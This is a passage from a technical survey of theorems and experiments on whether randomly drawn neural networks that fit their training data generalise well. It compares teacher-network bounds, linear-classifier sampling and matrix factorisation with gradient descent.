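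The proof needs at least 16 layers, binary inputs, and layers wider than n^(3/4), where n is the number of examples. With 60,000 examples, n^(3/4) is about 3,800, and 15 hidden layers of that width have nearly as many units as there are examples. The remaining error term grows with the ratio of units to examples, so at this size it would probably be too large for the result to be informative. The number of examples must also be much larger than the square of the number of inputs, which is about 615,000 for images with 784 pixels, or ten times the size of MNIST. The theorem applies to enormous datasets and doesn't yet give a number for any familiar one.

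### Teachers that are only approximately right

In *The Size of Teachers as a Measure of Data Complexity*, Dziugaite and Roy (2025) drop the assumption of a perfect teacher, which is a strange one for photographs, and ask how large a network has to be to reach each level of error. They also replace the requirement of a perfect fit by drawing their random networks from a Gibbs posterior, in which the probability of a setting of the weights falls exponentially as its training error rises.

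Write C(ε) for the size of the smallest network with error ε. In the slides for a talk on the paper, Dziugaite and Roy state the resulting bound on the error of a random network as the smallest value, over all ε, of

ε + O(√(ε C(ε) / n))

where O hides a constant factor. A larger teacher makes the first term smaller and the second larger, and the best compromise is where they are about equal, at ε ≈ C(ε)/n. If the size needed grows as a power of the accuracy, so that C(ε) is proportional to ε^(−p) for some power p, the error falls in proportion to n^(−1/(p+1)). With p = 1, quadrupling the data halves the error, and with p = 3 it takes 16 times as much data.

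Power laws of this kind resemble the empirical "scaling laws" that relate a network's error to the size of its training set. Dziugaite and Roy therefore use measured error to infer how fast C(ε) must grow. If the error falls more slowly than n^(−1/(p+1)), then C(ε) must grow faster than ε^(−p). For example, if error on some benchmark falls only as n^(−0.1), so that halving it takes about 1,000 times as much data, then no family of teachers whose size grows more slowly than ε^(−9) could explain that benchmark.

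This is an attractive way to measure how complex real data are, but it applies to ordinary training only if trained networks do at least as well as the random ones in the theorem. Otherwise, slow improvement could reflect a poor optimiser instead of complicated data. Dziugaite and Roy report nontrivial bounds on MNIST, so theirs is one of the few results here checked on a real dataset without a perfect teacher.

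### Zero error after a finite number of examples

The theorems so far guarantee that the error becomes small. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, from December 2025, gives conditions under which it becomes exactly zero. The task is regression, in which the network must output the right number and not just the right label. The teacher's outputs contain no noise, the student can reproduce the teacher exactly, and both are analytic, meaning that each equals a power series near every point. Networks of tanh or sigmoid units are analytic, but ReLU networks are not.

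The idea is familiar from solving equations. Each training example demands that the student's output equal a given number, which is one equation in the weights. A typical equation lowers the dimension of the set of solutions by one, as when two planes meet in a line. The weights that reproduce the teacher everywhere satisfy every such equation, so their dimension never falls. Eventually all other solutions form a set of lower dimension. They then have no volume relative to the teacher's copies, just as a line has no area, and a random interpolator is a copy of the teacher with probability 1. The number of examples this takes is at most

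(dimension of the weight space) − (dimension of the set of copies) + 1

Suppose the teacher doubles its input and the student multiplies its input by two weights, a and b. The weight space is two-dimensional and the copies form the one-dimensional curve ab = 2, so two examples are enough. The theorem gives only an upper limit, and here one example is enough unless its input is zero. A student that multiplies by four weights has a four-dimensional weight space and a three-dimensional set of copies, so the limit is again two. For deep linear networks in general, which have no activation function, the limit is one more than the teacher's number of parameters, however large the student is.

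For ordinary fully connected networks, the limit is one more than the sum of t_l s_(l−1) + t_l over the layers. This is the same count as for the plain student with discrete weights, so the networks in the table above would need 36,722 examples for zero error if their units were analytic. The discrete-weight theorem requires 509,000 examples to guarantee 10% error. Much of the difference arises because a class label carries at most one bit, while an exact real number carries unlimited information. This reliance on exact numbers is also why the result, in its present form, does not hold when there is noise.

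In experiments with small linear networks of two, four and six layers, 1,000 networks found by guess and check had low test loss once the number of examples passed the limit. The loss never reached zero because the networks fitted the data only approximately. A similar test with LeNet on MNIST is harder to interpret because it used Adam instead of guess and check to find the networks, and because the dimension of the set of copies was estimated from 30,000 trained networks.

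### Continuous weights

With continuous weights, a perfect copy of the teacher has probability zero, since each copied weight would have to take one exact value. Buzaglo and colleagues handled this only for networks with one hidden layer, by assuming that the data lie at least a certain distance from the boundaries of the teacher's units. For standard Gaussian data without a built-in gap, that distance was close to the precision of the computer's arithmetic, and the bound was no better than with discrete weights.

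Madhow and Wang extended the argument to deep ReLU networks in October 2026. In their notation, w is the width of the small network and d its depth, while W and D are the width and depth of the large one. The large network may be deeper as well as wider. Its weights are uniform over a range from −M to M, and it counts as fitting the data if every output is within a tolerance τ of its target. If some small network stays within τ/2 of the target function on all inputs, the probability that a random interpolator misses the target by more than τ on a new input is at most of order

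wdWD / n

apart from logarithms and factors that depend on the numbers of inputs and outputs.

The product comes from counting near-copies of the small network. In each layer of the large network, w units imitate the small one and the other W − w must stay silent. For the silent units it is enough to have strongly negative biases, because a ReLU unit with a negative total outputs zero. The weights then fall into three groups:

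- Weights between imitating units must lie close to the small network's values.
- Weights from imitating units to silent ones must be close to zero, so that they can't overcome the negative bias.
- Weights that lead out of silent units can take any value.

About wW weights are restricted in each layer, or wWD in all. Restricting a weight multiplies the volume by the fraction of the weight's full range in which it may still vary. Small changes to the weights can grow from layer to layer, so these fractions may have to shrink exponentially with the depth of the small network. This produces the extra factor d in the logarithm of the volume. For deep networks that are more stable, Madhow and Wang replace d with something smaller.

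The large network has about W²D weights, so the rate improves on a simple count of weights only if wd is smaller than W. With w = 20, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the product wdWD is 600,000, compared with 10 million weights. But the logarithms greatly increase the number of examples required. For 784 inputs between −1 and 1, M = 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, the full formula guarantees nothing with fewer than 19 million examples times a constant that grows with the number of inputs. The formula is useful for showing how the requirement grows with each quantity, but not for estimating how many examples a real network needs.

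ReLU networks cannot exactly represent some targets, such as a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at a boundary. Madhow and Wang handle these targets with a sequence of small networks that are wrong on an ever smaller share of inputs. For the jump, they can use increasingly steep ramps, and the probability of error still falls roughly as WD/n.

They also allow an adversary to change c of the n training targets by a limited amount. The large network then needs about c/D extra units in each layer to memorise the changes. Each memorising unit contributes to a narrow spike around one corrupted example, so the output elsewhere hardly changes. The rate becomes

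W(wD + c)d / n

which still goes to zero if c is a vanishing share of n and the network does not grow too fast. If a constant share q of the targets is corrupted, the guarantee is of order Wq. That is much weaker than the result of Harel and colleagues, in which the disagreement with the teacher is about q itself. In a network of width 1,000, Wq already reaches 1 when one target in 1,000 is wrong. The guarantee also holds only over a range of dataset sizes, and for very large n it slowly deteriorates.

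### Gaps between the theorems and trained networks

Apart from the fit-probability bound, every result above assumes that a fairly small network explains the data, at least approximately. In models where the data do not match the architecture in this way, most interpolators can be much worse than the one training finds. Nobody knows how small a network could be and still explain real images, and Buzaglo and colleagues point out that no network has reached zero test error even on MNIST. Estimates of P(S) avoid the small-network assumption, and because P(S) is at least p, they can never give a worse bound than the teacher argument. Their weakness is that, for thousands of images, they rely on the Gaussian process and expectation propagation.

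Most of the bounds also get worse as the large network grows, but this does not mean that wider random networks generalise worse. The proofs count only one way of imitating the teacher, so they may greatly underestimate the fit probability. In Peleg and Hein's guess-and-check experiments, the fit probability and test accuracy both stayed the same as networks got wider. Under their assumptions, the theorems rule out that width makes generalisation much worse, but they are too loose to predict whether it makes generalisation slightly worse, has no effect or improves it.

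Finally, the theorems describe random draws, not SGD. Buzaglo and colleagues argue that since bad interpolators are rare, an algorithm that generalises badly must be strongly biased toward a tiny set of them. Suppose SGD is at most K times as likely as a random draw to end at an interpolator with an error above ε. Then the bound for random draws also holds for SGD, with ln K added to the numerator. In the case with 60,000 examples and a bound of 9%, even K = 10^100 adds only 0.4 percentage points.

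This makes it plausible that the guarantee carries over to ordinary training, but no experiment has established it, and Mingard and colleagues' claim about high-error functions under SGD is still a conjecture. Gradient methods can reach the rare bad interpolators when set up to do so, as the poisoned networks of Huang and colleagues show. The bounds also don't show how much better SGD might be than a random draw. Pakman and colleagues found that SGD led by 5 to 14 percentage points with 600 images, but a lead of any size is consistent with the bounds as long as the random interpolators' error stays within them.

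## Models in which most fitting solutions are worse than the trained one

Like the perceptron in the section on untrained networks, a linear classifier labels an input by the sign of a weighted sum, but its inputs can be any numbers. It has no hidden layers, so researchers can sample its interpolators efficiently and, for some artificial data, calculate how well they perform. In some of these models nearly every interpolator performs well, while in others almost none performs as well as the one training finds.

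### Sampling linear interpolators

Theisen, Klusowski and Mahoney (2020), in *Good Classifiers are Abundant in the Interpolating Regime*, sampled linear classifiers that separate two classes of images. Each image has 784 pixels, so each classifier has 784 weights, and they used fewer than 784 training images so that many classifiers would fit. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change any predicted label, so only the direction of the weights matters. They treated all directions as equally likely.

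Guess and check would take far too long with hundreds of images. They used an algorithm called LIN-ESS, which moves from one interpolator to another:

1. Start with weights w that fit every training image, and draw a second set of weights v from a bell curve, ignoring the data.
2. Form the loop of weights w cos t + v sin t, where the angle t runs from 0 to 360 degrees.
3. For each training image, calculate the angles that give the correct label. They always make up half of the loop, because the classifier's output is also a sum of a cosine and a sine.
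4. Pick a random angle from the part of the loop where every label is correct, and repeat from there.

Every step produces an interpolator, and in the long run the samples cover all interpolating directions evenly. Theisen and colleagues discarded the first 1,000 samples and then kept every tenth one until they had 10,000.

With 350 training images of the digits 0 and 1, nearly all the interpolators classified at least 95% of test images correctly. With 350 images of shirts and trousers from Fashion-MNIST, about 60% of the interpolators reached 95% accuracy, and nearly all reached 92%.

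Some interpolators get nearly every test image wrong. Theisen and colleagues found them by adding as many as 433 misleading examples to the 350 real training images and training a classifier on the combined set. Any classifier that fits the combined set also fits the 350 real images. None of the 10,000 random samples did nearly as badly, so we can infer almost nothing about a typical interpolator from the worst one.

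"Good" in the paper's title means good relative to this worst case. Theisen and colleagues did not ask whether a typical interpolator is as good as one found by ordinary training.

### A typical error

They also tested artificial data in which each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points. As they increased the dimensions from 50 to 1,000, keeping the ratio of examples to dimensions fixed, the interpolators' error rates became more alike. The same happened on real images when they put a layer of random, untrained ReLU units in front of the classifier and increased the number of units. They conjectured that, under suitable conditions, almost all interpolators of a large model have the same error, which depends on the ratio of examples to weights.

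Chen and El Alaoui prove this for two kinds of artificial data in *How abundant are good interpolators?* Write d for the number of input coordinates, which is also the number of weights, and n for the number of training examples. Their results depend on the ratio α = n/d, which has to be small. Both models have a true direction θ*, a list of d numbers with length 1, and a signal strength λ:

- In the Gaussian mixture model, the two labels are equally likely. Each input is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate, plus a shift of length √λ along θ* for label +1 or in the opposite direction for label −1.
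- In the logistic model, the inputs are pure noise. If t is an input's component along θ*, its label is +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−√λ t)).

They measure a classifier's quality by its overlap x with the true direction, the cosine of the angle between them. A classifier with an overlap of 1 points in the true direction, and one with an overlap of 0 has 50% error. In the mixture model, the error is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −√λ x. At λ = 1 even the true direction has an error of 16%, because some points from each cloud lie on the other cloud's side.

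They also vary the definition of fitting. The classifier's output, with its sign flipped for examples labelled −1, is positive when the answer is correct. The classifier fits if this number is at least κ for every training example. With κ = 0 this is ordinary interpolation, while a negative κ allows small mistakes.

### How rare each level of performance is

Their main theorem is a large deviation principle, a statement about how fast the probability of an unusual outcome shrinks as a system grows. The share of interpolators with an overlap close to x is approximately

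exp(−d [F(x*) − F(x)])

where x* is the overlap at which F is largest. Almost all interpolators therefore have an overlap close to x*, and the share with any other overlap falls exponentially with the number of dimensions. The function F is

F(x) = min over q of { α E[ln N(u)] + q / (2(1 − q)) + ½ ln((1 − x²)(1 − q)) }

u = (κ − xS − √((1 − x²)q) Z) / √((1 − x²)(1 − q))

Here N(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds u, and E is an average over Z and S. Z is standard normal noise, and S is a training example's component along θ*, with its sign flipped if the label is −1. The q that gives the minimum at x* is the overlap between two random interpolators after removing their components along θ*.

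The first term of the formula increases with the overlap x because directions closer to θ* are more likely to fit the data. But nearly all directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular to θ*, so the last term, which contains the factor 1 − x², decreases as the overlap grows. With few examples, α is small and the last term dominates.

For the mixture model with κ = 0 and a small α, the formula simplifies to

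F(x) ≈ constant + 0.8 α √λ x − x²/2

This is largest at x* ≈ 0.8 α √λ, so the typical overlap grows only in proportion to the number of examples.

The theorem holds with high probability over the training data whenever α is below a threshold. The threshold depends on λ, and also on κ if κ is positive, but the proof doesn't give its numerical value.

### Comparison with computed solutions

Chen and El Alaoui compared typical interpolators with those found by two practical methods, gradient descent and a linear program from *Tractability from overparametrization* (Montanari, Zhong and Zhou, 2021). The second method flips the sign of the inputs labelled −1 and averages all the inputs to get a rough estimate v of the true direction. It then finds the weights that agree best with v while fitting every example.

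In the logistic model, the linear program's solution has an overlap of order √α as κ becomes very negative. A typical interpolator has an overlap of at most order α for any κ ≤ 0. When α is small, √α is much larger than α, so interpolators as good as the linear program's solution are exponentially rare.

It's easy to see where √α comes from. When κ is very negative the fitting condition hardly matters, so the program just returns v, scaled to length 1. In the mixture model, v equals √λ θ* plus averaged noise of length about 1/√α, which gives it an overlap of

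√(αλ / (1 + αλ)) ≈ √(αλ)

For example, suppose λ = 1 and there are 30 examples in 3,000 dimensions, so α = 0.01. The typical overlap is 0.008 and the overlap of v is 0.10. With so few examples, v almost certainly labels all of them correctly, so it is also an interpolator. According to the formula, only a few in a million interpolators match its overlap. With 300 examples in 30,000 dimensions, that share falls to about 10^-55.

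These rare solutions are still poor. In the mixture model, an overlap of 0.10 gives an error of 46.0%, compared with 49.7% for the typical interpolator. At α = 0.1 the difference is larger, about 38% compared with 47%. Even a modest improvement can be extremely rare in a high-dimensional space, so we can infer very little from exponential rarity about how much better the rare solutions are.

The √α result covers only a limiting case, so Chen and El Alaoui also ran simulations with κ = 0, λ = 1 and d = 3,000. They varied α from 0.01 to 1 and averaged 20 trials for each value. In both data models, gradient descent and the linear program clearly beat the typical interpolator at every α tested.

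### Why one random draw does badly

With α = 0.1, the training inputs span only a tenth of the dimensions. A random interpolator has random weights in the other nine-tenths, which the training data don't constrain, and those weights add noise to its output on new inputs. Gradient descent started from zero avoids this noise because each step is a combination of training inputs, which leaves those weights at zero, as in the linear example in the first section.

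Averaging many random interpolators removes most of this noise. When α is small, two random interpolators have an overlap of only about 0.6α, so their random parts largely cancel. The equations imply that the average has an overlap of about √(αλ) with the true direction, the same as v. The average is therefore about as informative as a computed solution, even though nearly every individual interpolator is much worse.

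Chen and El Alaoui also analyse the true Bayesian posterior for this model, which allows for noise and does not require a perfect fit. A single draw from it has an overlap of αλ/(1 + αλ), or 0.09 when α = 0.1 and λ = 1. This is only slightly more than the typical interpolator's overlap of about 0.07, so the requirement to fit every example is not the main problem either. The average over the posterior has an overlap of 0.30. A comparison between one trained network and one random network may partly measure this benefit of averaging.

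### Signal strength and amount of data

Theisen and colleagues had a theorem of their own that seemed to show that good classifiers are abundant in the mixture model. It assumes that if one flips the sign of the examples labelled −1 and scales every example to length 1, then every pair of examples has the same positive inner product ρ. The typical error is then about

(1 − ρ) / (nρ)

With ρ = 0.1 and 350 examples, this is 2.6%.

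Chen and El Alaoui point out that the assumption requires a strong signal, meaning that the distance between the two clouds grows with the number of dimensions. With λ = 1 and 3,000 dimensions, the inner products average about 0.0003 but vary by about 0.018, so nearly half of them are negative. The formula then fails, giving an error of about 1/(αλ), which is 1,000% at α = 0.1.

The experiments of Theisen and colleagues also used stronger signals. In their artificial data, each cloud's centre was 2 or 5 standard deviations from the midpoint, compared with 1 in the simulations of Chen and El Alaoui. The best possible error was 2.3% at 2 standard deviations and less than one in a million at 5. Zeros and ones are also easy to tell apart. The two papers' results are therefore consistent given the difference in signal strength, since x* rises with λ and the typical interpolator becomes good when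 the signal is very strong.

More data also helps, because as α grows, fewer directions fit all the examples, and those that remain lie closer to the true one. For the logistic model, Montanari and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds on the overlap of every interpolator, and these bounds approach each other as α increases. In one of their calculations, with a negative κ and about 438 examples per dimension, the linear program's solution was near the best end of the possible range. They left open how unusual such solutions are, and Chen and El Alaoui answered that question only for small α. Pakman and colleagues saw a similar trend in binary networks, where gradient descent's advantage generally shrank with more data.

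More data can only partly close the gap at κ = 0, because the labels in both models are noisy and, beyond some number of examples, no linear classifier fits them all. For completely random labels, that number is two per dimension. Closing the gap entirely requires a stronger signal or a looser definition of fitting.

### Matrix factorisation gets worse with width

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander and colleagues give what they believe is the first proof that gradient descent can generalise better than guess and check. They study how to recover a hidden matrix W* from fewer measurements than it has entries. Each measurement is the sum of the entries of W* after each is multiplied by the matching entry of a known matrix.

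Many matrices agree with the measurements, but W* has low rank, meaning all its rows are combinations of a few of them. In a matrix of rank one, every row is a multiple of the same row. A 5 × 5 matrix of rank one has only 9 free numbers instead of 25, so 15 measurements can be enough to identify it.

The network represents its guess as a product of weight matrices:

W = W_d σ(W_{d−1} σ(… σ(W_1) …))

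Here d is the depth, no longer the number of input coordinates. The activation σ acts on each entry separately. The inner matrices have width k, which is large enough for W to have any rank. Guess and check redraws all the weights at random until the average squared error on the measurements falls below a threshold.

The first theorem covers antisymmetric activations, which satisfy σ(−a) = −σ(a), such as tanh or the identity (no activation). The random weights must come from a symmetric distribution with Kaiming scaling. As the width goes to infinity, a network found by guess and check to fit the measurements becomes just as likely to generalise well as one drawn without looking at the data. For normally distributed weights, the two probabilities differ by at most order 1/√k.

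This happens because the entries of W become independent and normally distributed as the width grows. The measurements then carry no information about the parts of W that they leave undetermined.

The Gaussian process that predicted digits well in earlier sections describes the same infinite-width limit, but the results differ because the inputs do. Each column of W is the network's output for an input with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Two different inputs of this kind share no nonzero entries, and with an antisymmetric activation, a random network's outputs for them are uncorrelated. Two pictures of the same digit share many pixels, so a random network that labels one correctly is more likely to label the other correctly too.

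For gradient descent, Alexander and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem by Soltanolkotabi and colleagues about two-layer networks without an activation function. The theorem assumes that the measurements roughly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix, so different low-rank matrices give different measurements. Gradient descent then comes close to W* with high probability at any sufficiently large width, provided the initial weights have a variance of order k^(−13.5) or less, where k is the width. At width 100, this is about 10^-27, ignoring constants. In this proof, the advantage of gradient descent therefore comes from combining gradient steps with extremely small initial weights, which favours low-rank matrices.

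### Matrix factorisation gets better with depth

The second theorem shows that guess and check improves with depth. It assumes that there is no activation, that W* has rank one and norm one, and that the measurements preserve the size of low-rank matrices in the same sense. The random weights are also rescaled so that their product always has norm one. Among guesses with a training loss below a threshold, the share whose test loss exceeds a constant times that threshold is then at most of order 1/d.

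A product of many random matrices is almost always close to rank one. Each matrix stretches some directions more than others, and the differences multiply from layer to layer until one direction dominates. Deep random networks therefore tend to produce the kind of matrix that the theorem assumes W* to be.

In their main experiments, Alexander and colleagues recovered 5 × 5 matrices of rank one from 15 measurements, with eight trials per setting. They drew 10^8 random networks per trial when varying width and 10^9 when varying depth from 2 to 10. Guess and check got worse as width increased, until it was no better than chance, but improved with depth until it approached the performance of gradient descent. The pattern also held for uniformly distributed weights, for matrices of rank two, and for leaky ReLU units, which the theorems do not cover. Gradient descent did well at every width with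 tanh or no activation, but less well with leaky ReLU. Ordinary ReLU units set so many entries to zero that guess and check took too long.

The width experiments counted a guess as fitting if its average squared error was at most 0.02, which is a loose threshold because a matrix of zeros would have an error of only about 0.04. Many of the accepted guesses therefore left nearly half the variation in the measurements unexplained. The first theorem has a related gap. It fixes the threshold before the width grows, so it does not rule out that a stricter threshold at each width would restore good generalisation. A further theorem closes this gap, but only under stricter assumptions.

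In Peleg and Hein's LeNet experiments, width made almost no difference to random interpolators and depth made them worse. Therefore, neither pattern is a general property of width or depth.

### Why these results are compatible with the positive theorems

The theorems in the previous section guarantee that random interpolators have low error, and none of them conflicts with the results above. The table compares their conditions.

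| Setting | Amount of data | What random weights favour | Typical interpolator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large network, small teacher | Large compared with the number of weights to copy | Functions that small networks can compute | Low error |
| Linear classifier, weak signal | Few examples per weight | No direction over any other | Worse than the computed solutions |
| Linear classifier, strong signal | Few examples per weight | No direction over any other | Low error |
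| Wide matrix factorisation | Fewer measurements than entries | Matrices with independent entries | No better than chance |
| Deep matrix factorisation | Fewer measurements than entries | Matrices close to rank one | Low error if the target has rank one |

The theorems apply to very different amounts of data. If only one setting of the weights is correct, as in linear regression, *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* guarantees zero error once there is one more noise-free example than there are weights. A model with 3,000 weights would therefore need 3,001 examples. The theorem of Chen and El Alaoui applies when the labels are noisy and the number of examples is a small fraction of the number of weights. Chen and El Alaoui also compare their result with the theorem of Harel and colleagues on wrong labels, which requires a number of examples roughly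 proportional to the square of the teacher's number of weights. By analogy, a linear classifier with 3,000 weights would need about 9 million examples. Similarly, 25 independent measurements would determine every entry of a 5 × 5 matrix, so any exact interpolator would be correct.

The teacher theorems also rely on redundancy, which a linear classifier lacks because each direction gives a different function. The prior therefore gives every direction equal weight, and all the information about θ* has to come from the examples. In 3,000 dimensions, the probability that a random direction has an overlap of 0.9 or more with the true one is about 10^-1,080.

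However, redundancy alone is not enough. A wide matrix factorisation is highly redundant, since many pairs of factors have the same product, but this redundancy does not favour low-rank matrices. The deep factorisation succeeds because its prior favours low-rank matrices and the target W* has low rank. If W* had full rank, the same prior would make success less likely.

A strong signal can compensate for a prior that favours no particular direction, as it does for the linear classifiers of zeros and ones. Each example then provides much more information about the right direction, so a typical interpolator can be accurate even with fewer examples than weights.

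### What linear and factorised models leave out

These models show that a perfect fit with many spare parameters does not guarantee that most interpolators generalise well. They are weaker evidence about how often most interpolators generalise poorly in real networks, because they lack a prior that strongly favours some functions and happens to suit the data. Such a prior is what makes it plausible that random interpolators generalise well in real networks.

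The data of Chen and El Alaoui are also unusual, because the inputs are noise in every direction but one. In photographs, nearby pixels are strongly correlated and images of the same class resemble each other, so far fewer directions may be random than the number of pixels suggests. This may partly explain why random linear classifiers did so well on digits with fewer than half as many images as weights.

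The explanation for gradient descent's advantage is also specific to linear classifiers that start from zero. It does not apply to deep networks, because they start from random weights of ordinary size and their hidden layers learn new features during training. Gradient descent does better than typical interpolators in several experiments with small deep networks, but the results for linear classifiers do not establish that it does so for the same reason.
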